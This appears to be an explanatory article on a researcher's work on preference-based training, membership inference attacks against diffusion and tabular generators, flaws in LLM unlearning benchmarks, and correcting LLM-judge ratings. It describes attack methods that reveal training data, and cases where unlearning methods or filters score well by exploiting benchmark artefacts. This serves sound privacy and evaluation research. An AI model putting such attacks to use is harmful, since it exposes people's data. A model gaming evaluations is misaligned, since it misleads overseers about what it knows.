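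All the experiments used simple choice problems or simulated control tasks, with programmed rules in place of human judges. On circular preferences among three options, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while the reward-model method typically settled on a single option. Where a true score existed, SPO matched the reward-model method or learned faster. When the researchers flipped some preferences at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise. SPO did better than the reward-model method when a simulated robot had to earn a lot early and hold back at the end, but the reward model in that test scored each moment separately, so it was badly suited to the task.

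The paper's experiments did not include language models, where SPO would also require more computation because the model has to produce at least two outputs per prompt for comparison. The theory gives strong reason to think that reward models can go wrong, but these experiments can't show how often circular preferences do real damage in a chatbot.

### Why does reinforcement learning beat direct fitting?

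Wu next asked why the usual method works as well as it does. He and Swamy studied the question with Sanjiban Choudhury, Wen Sun and Drew Bagnell, who works at Carnegie Mellon and the self-driving company Aurora. Wu, Swamy, Choudhury and Bagnell had published a game-theoretic account of learning by imitation in 2021.

There are two common ways to train a language model on comparisons. Offline methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) directly make the preferred outputs more likely relative to the rejected ones. Online methods first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model on the reward model's scores for newly generated outputs. Online methods usually give better results, which is odd because they use no extra information about what people want. Fitting the reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any, and the new outputs come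 from the language model itself.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, fitting a language model directly to human comparisons produces the same model as fitting a reward model first and then using reinforcement learning. A language model π defines a score, r(x) = log π(x). If the reward model can express exactly the same scores as the language model, fitting either one to the comparisons gives the same best score, log π̂(x), where π̂ is the model that direct fitting produces. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied outputs then makes the probability of x proportional to e^r(x), which is e^(log π̂(x)) = π̂(x), so it also produces π̂.

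The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A second theorem includes the penalty, but requires that the language model can represent the ideal solution. Neither theorem depends on the amount of data.

The researchers then tried to recreate these conditions. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 comparisons. The reward model and the language model had the same starting point, the same data and almost the same architecture. The researchers used DPO for both offline and online training. For the online version, the language model generated 25 summaries of each post, and the researchers trained it on the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. Online training still did better when GPT-4o judged the results, and the gap stayed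 at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the number of comparisons.

They first considered five other explanations, some from earlier work and some of their own:

| Explanation for the online advantage | Why it seems insufficient |
|---|---|
| A model's own outputs are more useful for training | The labels on them come from a reward model that learned from the same comparisons |
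| Online training keeps the model closer to its starting point | Both versions had the same penalty for moving away |
| Extra examples make the best model easier to find | Nearly tripling the online training set barely helped |
| Reward models benefit from more varied data | Online training still helped when all the summaries came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar outputs | They do, but they also do better on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

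The first row gives an argument rather than an experiment, and the researchers did not claim to have ruled out any of the five as a contributing factor.

They favour the explanation that judging outputs is easier to learn than producing them. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while someone walking through it must know the right direction at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, training the reward model will produce a good simple judge. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider language models that score well under some simple judge, whereas direct fitting searches through all language models. The theorems don't cover this effect because they compare what the two kinds of model can represent, not how much data is needed to learn it.

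This explanation fits the finding that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size. It also predicts that the online advantage will disappear when producing an output is as easy as judging it. The researchers first tested this with two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by only about one point. Online training did not help at all in a second test, which scored summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of a reference summary's wording they reproduce in the same order. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out.

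These predictions could have failed, but both results have other possible explanations. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post may be so alike that a model can learn little from the best and worst. A reward model that was never given the reference text will predict ROUGE-L scores poorly, so online training would probably fail under several of the rival explanations too. Swamy and colleagues claimed only that they found the least evidence against their own hypothesis. Their models were also small by 2025 standards, and they tested only summarisation.

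Later work supports parts of the account without testing it directly. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes earlier studies in which DPO did much better when researchers kept collecting new comparisons from the latest model. Those studies confirm the online advantage but not the reason for it. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) addresses the reason more directly, using a theoretical result by Amrith Setlur and colleagues. When a model learns from n examples by imitating experts who solve problems in different ways, its shortfall shrinks at best like 1/√n, while the shortfall from using a learned judge shrinks like 1/n. With 100 times as much data, the first falls by at most a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

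*Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge computer code, found that the advantage of a fully online method over DPO fell from 23.27 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 points at 14 billion. A method that generated outputs in large batches, which is closer to what Swamy and colleagues did, had no consistent advantage over DPO in the larger models. The comparison changed the training algorithm as well as the data, so it doesn't refute their explanation, but it suggests that the online advantage may be smaller for larger models, at least on this task.

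## Testing claims about privacy, unlearning and automated judges

The puffle entry's mathematical guarantee was worthless, so only an attack could show how well it protected people. The builders of many AI systems similarly claim, without proof, that their systems are private or have forgotten something. Wu and his colleagues have developed ways to test such claims and argued that some popular tests are misleading.

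### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. Homer's attack on the genetic studies was an early example. A successful attack can reveal something sensitive by itself, for instance if everyone in the training data had the same disease. It can also refute a claim of differential privacy. If a model is ε-differentially private, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most e^ε × 1% of members.

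In *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression* (2024), Tang, Wu and colleagues, including Kearns and Roth, attacked diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A diffusion model usually reconstructs the images it trained on a little better than other images, so a low reconstruction error is evidence that an image was in the training set. The simplest attack flags every image whose error is below a single threshold. This can go wrong because some images are easier to reconstruct than others, regardless of whether the model trained on them. The attack may flag a photo of a clear blue sky that the model never saw in training and miss a photo of a crowded street that it did.

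Quantile regression sets a separate threshold for each image. The attacker collects similar images that were not in the training data, measures the model's error on each, and trains a small neural network to predict a threshold for any image. Only a fraction α of comparable unseen images should have errors below that threshold. If α is 1%, training penalises a threshold above an image's measured error 99 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so that the network learns to predict the right value. The attacker flags an image as training data if its error is below its threshold, and so wrongly flags about 1% of images that were not used in training.

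On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, a single threshold detected 9.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while separate thresholds detected 99.94%. The attack took a majority vote among seven networks with 5,666 parameters each, while the diffusion model had about 710 million. The strongest rival attack did almost as well at the same false-positive rate, but it requires training several copies of the diffusion model. Tang and colleagues estimated that for another image collection this training would take 12 days on one processor, compared with about 36 minutes for their method.

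At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 99.86% of CIFAR-10 training images. A model that allows this cannot satisfy differential privacy with an ε below about 6.9. However, the attacker needed the model's internal parameters and a supply of similar images. The models had also been trained on small sets of low-resolution images, which makes memorisation more likely. A large commercial image generator might leak much less.

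### The MIDST competition

Tables of personal records were harder to attack than images. In the 2025 MIDST competition, the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, trained diffusion models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank and used the models to produce synthetic data. Entrants received lists of real transactions and had to identify the half that had been in the training data. They could practise on 30 models for which the organisers revealed the answers.

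There were four tracks. In the "white-box" tracks entrants could inspect the model, and in the "black-box" tracks they had only its synthetic output. The models in the single-table tracks had learned from transactions alone, while the others had also learned from linked tables about the bank's clients, loans and cards. The score was the percentage of members an entrant detected while wrongly flagging at most 10% of non-members. Vector Institute's *Announcing the Winners of the MIDST Challenge!* gives these results:

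| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | Tartan Federer, 46% | Yan Pang, 39% |
| White-box, multiple tables | Tartan Federer, 35% | None |
| Black-box, single table | Tartan Federer, 25% | CITADEL & UQAM, 22% |
| Black-box, multiple tables | Tartan Federer, 23% | Cyber@BGU, 20% |

Tartan Federer was Wu's team with Xiaoyu Wu, Yifei Pang and Terrance Liu. Given 100 members and 100 non-members, a score of 46% means the attack correctly flags 46 members and wrongly flags up to 10 non-members. Random guessing would catch 10 members. About 82% of the flagged candidates would be members, but only because half of all the candidates are. With 100 members among 10,000 candidates, the attack would still flag 46 members but also up to 990 non-members, so fewer than one in 20 flagged candidates would be a member.

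The team began with SecMI, an established attack on image models, and found that it did little better than chance on tables. The measured error depended heavily on which random noise the attacker added to a record. In *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each transaction's error with 300 different draws of noise at seven noise levels, then trained a small neural network on these 2,100 numbers to recognise members. In the team's own white-box tests on single tables, this detected 45% of members. The best of 1,000 individual noise draws detected 36%, and a real attacker could not know which draw was best. For the black-box tracks, they trained a substitute model on the synthetic data and measured its errors instead.

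The organisers, Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026), concluded in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* that synthetic data are not private by default, but they could not say whether other kinds of generator leak as much. Most entrants attacked only one of the two single-table models, TabDDPM, and the few who attacked both did better against TabDDPM. The other model may be safer, or researchers may have studied its type less. The organisers were also puzzled that white-box scores were lower for multiple tables, since entrants could have ignored the extra tables and used their single-table attacks.

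That track also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of privacy. Every other team did about as well as random guessing, so the generator would have looked safe without Tartan Federer's result. A successful attack is much more informative, because detecting 46% of members at a 10% false-positive rate rules out differential privacy with any ε below about 1.5.

### Has the model really forgotten?

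In machine unlearning, a model should behave as if it had never learned one set of data, called the forget set, while keeping its performance on another, called the retain set. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would work, but it is extremely expensive for a large language model, and outsiders rarely have the full training data. Researchers therefore adjust the trained model, then test whether it fails questions about the forget set and still correctly answers questions about the retain set.

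*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024, revised April 2025) argues that these benchmarks can be "actively misleading". It is the clearest public position Wu has co-signed, and he wrote it with Pratiksha Thaker, Shengyuan Hu, Neil Kale, Yash Maurya and Virginia Smith. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% relied on such benchmarks.

Their main objection is that benchmarks keep the two lists artificially separate, so a method can do well by recognising which list a question comes from, without removing any knowledge. To test this, they made small changes to two popular benchmarks.

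TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, some of whom a model must forget. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. In one example, a model that had never trained on the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and got the second right. A model unlearned with a method based on preference optimisation refused to answer either. A model unlearned with another method, ECO, answered both correctly, so the "forgotten" fact was still available. Across all the pairs, models unlearned with either method did much worse on the retained authors than when those questions were asked alone, usually because they refused the whole request. Scores for gradient ascent, an older and simpler method, were stable but lower to begin with.

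WMDP tests whether a model has lost knowledge that could help someone make weapons or launch cyberattacks, and uses ordinary academic questions as the retain set. The researchers replaced one wrong answer to each academic question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be forgotten. This should make a question about, say, algebra slightly easier, and the original model's accuracy did generally rise. After unlearning with RMU, the benchmark's main method, accuracy fell by 28 points overall and by nearly 30 in college biology, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A version of RMU with extra training for robustness did worse than guessing in every subject.

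The second objection is that benchmarks often leave the target of unlearning ambiguous, which encourages people to design methods around the test questions. Thaker and colleagues built a filter that searched each TOFU question and answer for a forgotten author's name and, if it found one, replaced the answer with a refusal. It was at least 99.7% accurate on every version of the test, although it left the model unchanged. ECO's filter for WMDP relied on an even less relevant clue. The testing software put a heading above each question, and only the harmless subjects had "college" in theirs. Without the headings, the filter's accuracy dropped to 37%, which is worse than random guessing.

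Sometimes it isn't clear what successful unlearning would look like. RMU reduced accuracy on college virology to about the level of guessing, and WMDP counts this drop as damage to the retain set. But a model that has really lost dangerous knowledge about viruses might well be worse at ordinary virology too.

The paper recommends that benchmark designers specify which data a model should forget, vary the format of the questions and keep some of them hidden from developers. It also recommends that researchers state what kind of attacker they assume, and use the terms "censorship" or "alignment" for attempts to block a whole topic. It suggests using membership inference to measure what remains, and calls for formal definitions and more efficient ways to retrain.

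They prefer models that are private from the start, for example through differential privacy. If one person's data barely affect a model, there is little to unlearn when that person leaves. But the protection weakens for larger groups. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one person becomes ε = 10 for a group of 100. Large deletion requests would therefore need either a very strict guarantee, which makes the model less accurate, or some other method.

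The altered questions were ordinary questions that a user might ask, so it is hard to dismiss the failures as the result of an unrealistic attack. But the tests covered only five unlearning methods and fairly small models, and gradient ascent withstood the altered questions. The results show that a good benchmark score can be misleading, but they don't show that unlearning can't work.

The group extended this argument in *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025). They wrote combined questions for four benchmarks and found that existing methods did much worse on the new tests, and that gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods. They noted that some questions belong to both lists, such as one about Botox for migraines, which is medically useful but concerns a toxin that could be used as a weapon. Hu, Yiwei Fu, Wu and Smith also reported in 2025 that apparently removed knowledge can return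 after harmless further training.

### Better benchmarks, or a narrower term?

One way to test measures of forgetting is to try them on models whose training is known. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), including three of TOFU's creators, did this in *OpenUnlearning*, which also combined three benchmarks in one software package. They trained 30 models on the forget set and 30 without it, then checked how well each of 12 measures distinguished the two groups. They also checked whether models that appeared to have forgotten something still appeared to after being compressed.

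The results complicate Thaker and colleagues' advice to use membership inference. Three of the four membership inference measures separated the groups well, scoring 0.92 or 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all four did poorly on the compression test, scoring between 0.48 and 0.61 out of 1. Extraction strength, which measures how little of a text a model needs to complete the rest, scored 0.92 and 0.95 on the two tests. Membership inference could be defended on the grounds that a good measure should change if compression brings knowledge back, but a company that relied on the reading before compression would have been wrong to think the data were gone.

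Dorna and colleagues also show why more forgetting isn't always better. A model retrained without the forget set scored 0.31 for forgetting, because it could still partly answer some questions. The most aggressive unlearning method scored 0.97, far above the retrained model's score, which was the target. SimNPO ranked first of the eight methods compared, but other ways of combining the scores gave very different rankings. The package keeps the forget and retain questions separate, so it doesn't address Thaker and colleagues' main objection.

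Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, doubt that better measurement would be enough. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, they distinguish between removing information from a model and stopping it from producing certain outputs. They argue that unlearning is not a general solution for privacy, copyright or safety because of mismatches between these goals and what is technically feasible. For example, a model trained without any pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something very similar if a user described the costume. The authors include Seth Neel, Wu's co-author on fairness, and Vitaly Shmatikov, who helped identify the Netflix users.

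In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose restricting the term to the first goal. By their definition, a method unlearns a forget set only if the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that set. One way to make this precise is to require the differential privacy inequality, with its small δ, to hold in both directions between the unlearned and retrained models. By this standard, WMDP doesn't measure unlearning because it has no retrained model for comparison. TOFU has one, but some later papers that use TOFU leave it out.

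The definition also covers skills. Suppose a company trains a model on stolen solutions to maths problems, and a court orders the company to make the model unlearn them. The model may refuse to repeat the solutions but still be better at maths because of them. Yoon and colleagues would count the unlearning as successful only if a model that had never trained on the solutions would be equally good at maths.

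This goes further than Thaker and colleagues' request for separate terms, and it would make claims about deleting someone's data much easier to check. It is less useful for safety, because a model retrained without one dangerous article would meet the definition even if it learned the same dangerous facts from another.

### Correcting a language model's ratings

Many benchmarks also use language models to grade answers, as Swamy and colleagues did with GPT-4o in work on summaries. This is far cheaper than paying people, but the grades can be systematically wrong. Collecting some human ratings helps, unless the raters differ from the people who will use the system. Raters may also skip upsetting material, which makes the remaining ratings unrepresentative.

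Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper Wu co-wrote, correct for both problems. They first ask a language model to rate each answer as if it were a person of a given age, gender and so on. They then use the human ratings to train a second model, which predicts what a person would say from the language model's rating and the details of the rater and the answer. The final estimate is

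(average predicted rating for the intended users) + (weighted average of human rating − predicted rating).

The weights make the group of human raters resemble the intended users. Suppose 60% of a health chatbot's users are over 60, but only 20% of the raters are. Each older rater then gets a weight of 3 and each younger rater a weight of 0.5. If the predictions are 8 points too high for older people and 2 points too high for younger people, the weighted correction is −5.6 points, which lowers an average predicted score of 70 to 64.4. Without the weights, the correction would be only −3.2 points.

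The method is "doubly robust" because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of rater and answer, the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the second term cancels the errors in the predictions. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it can be small even if neither model is very good. A poor language model judge makes the predictions harder to learn but doesn't by itself make the estimate invalid.

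The most important assumption is that paid raters and real users with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same answer alike. This fails if, for example, patients judge medical advice more harshly than healthy people of the same age and the data don't record who is ill. The raters must also include some people like each kind of user, because weighting can't correct for a group that is missing entirely.

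The researchers tested whether the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true average rating about 95% of the time, using artificial data and two collections of real chatbot conversations, PRISM and DICES. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true average, averaged over the test conditions.

| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |
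| Best earlier method (RePPI) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The new intervals were wider than RePPI's, which explains some of the improvement, but the estimates were also closer to the truth. DICES is the most realistic test because its ratings came from people, whereas GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM. On DICES, the intervals missed the true value 14% of the time, nearly three times the intended rate.

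In most of the tests, the researchers simulated the language model's ratings by adding errors to the correct ones. On PRISM and DICES, the intervals were as reliable as intended when the simulated ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.65 or higher. GPT-5's real ratings on DICES correlated at only 0.43. Ratings from several real models still worked about as well as simulated ratings with a correlation of 0.6, so the method may work better with a weak judge than the simulations suggest.
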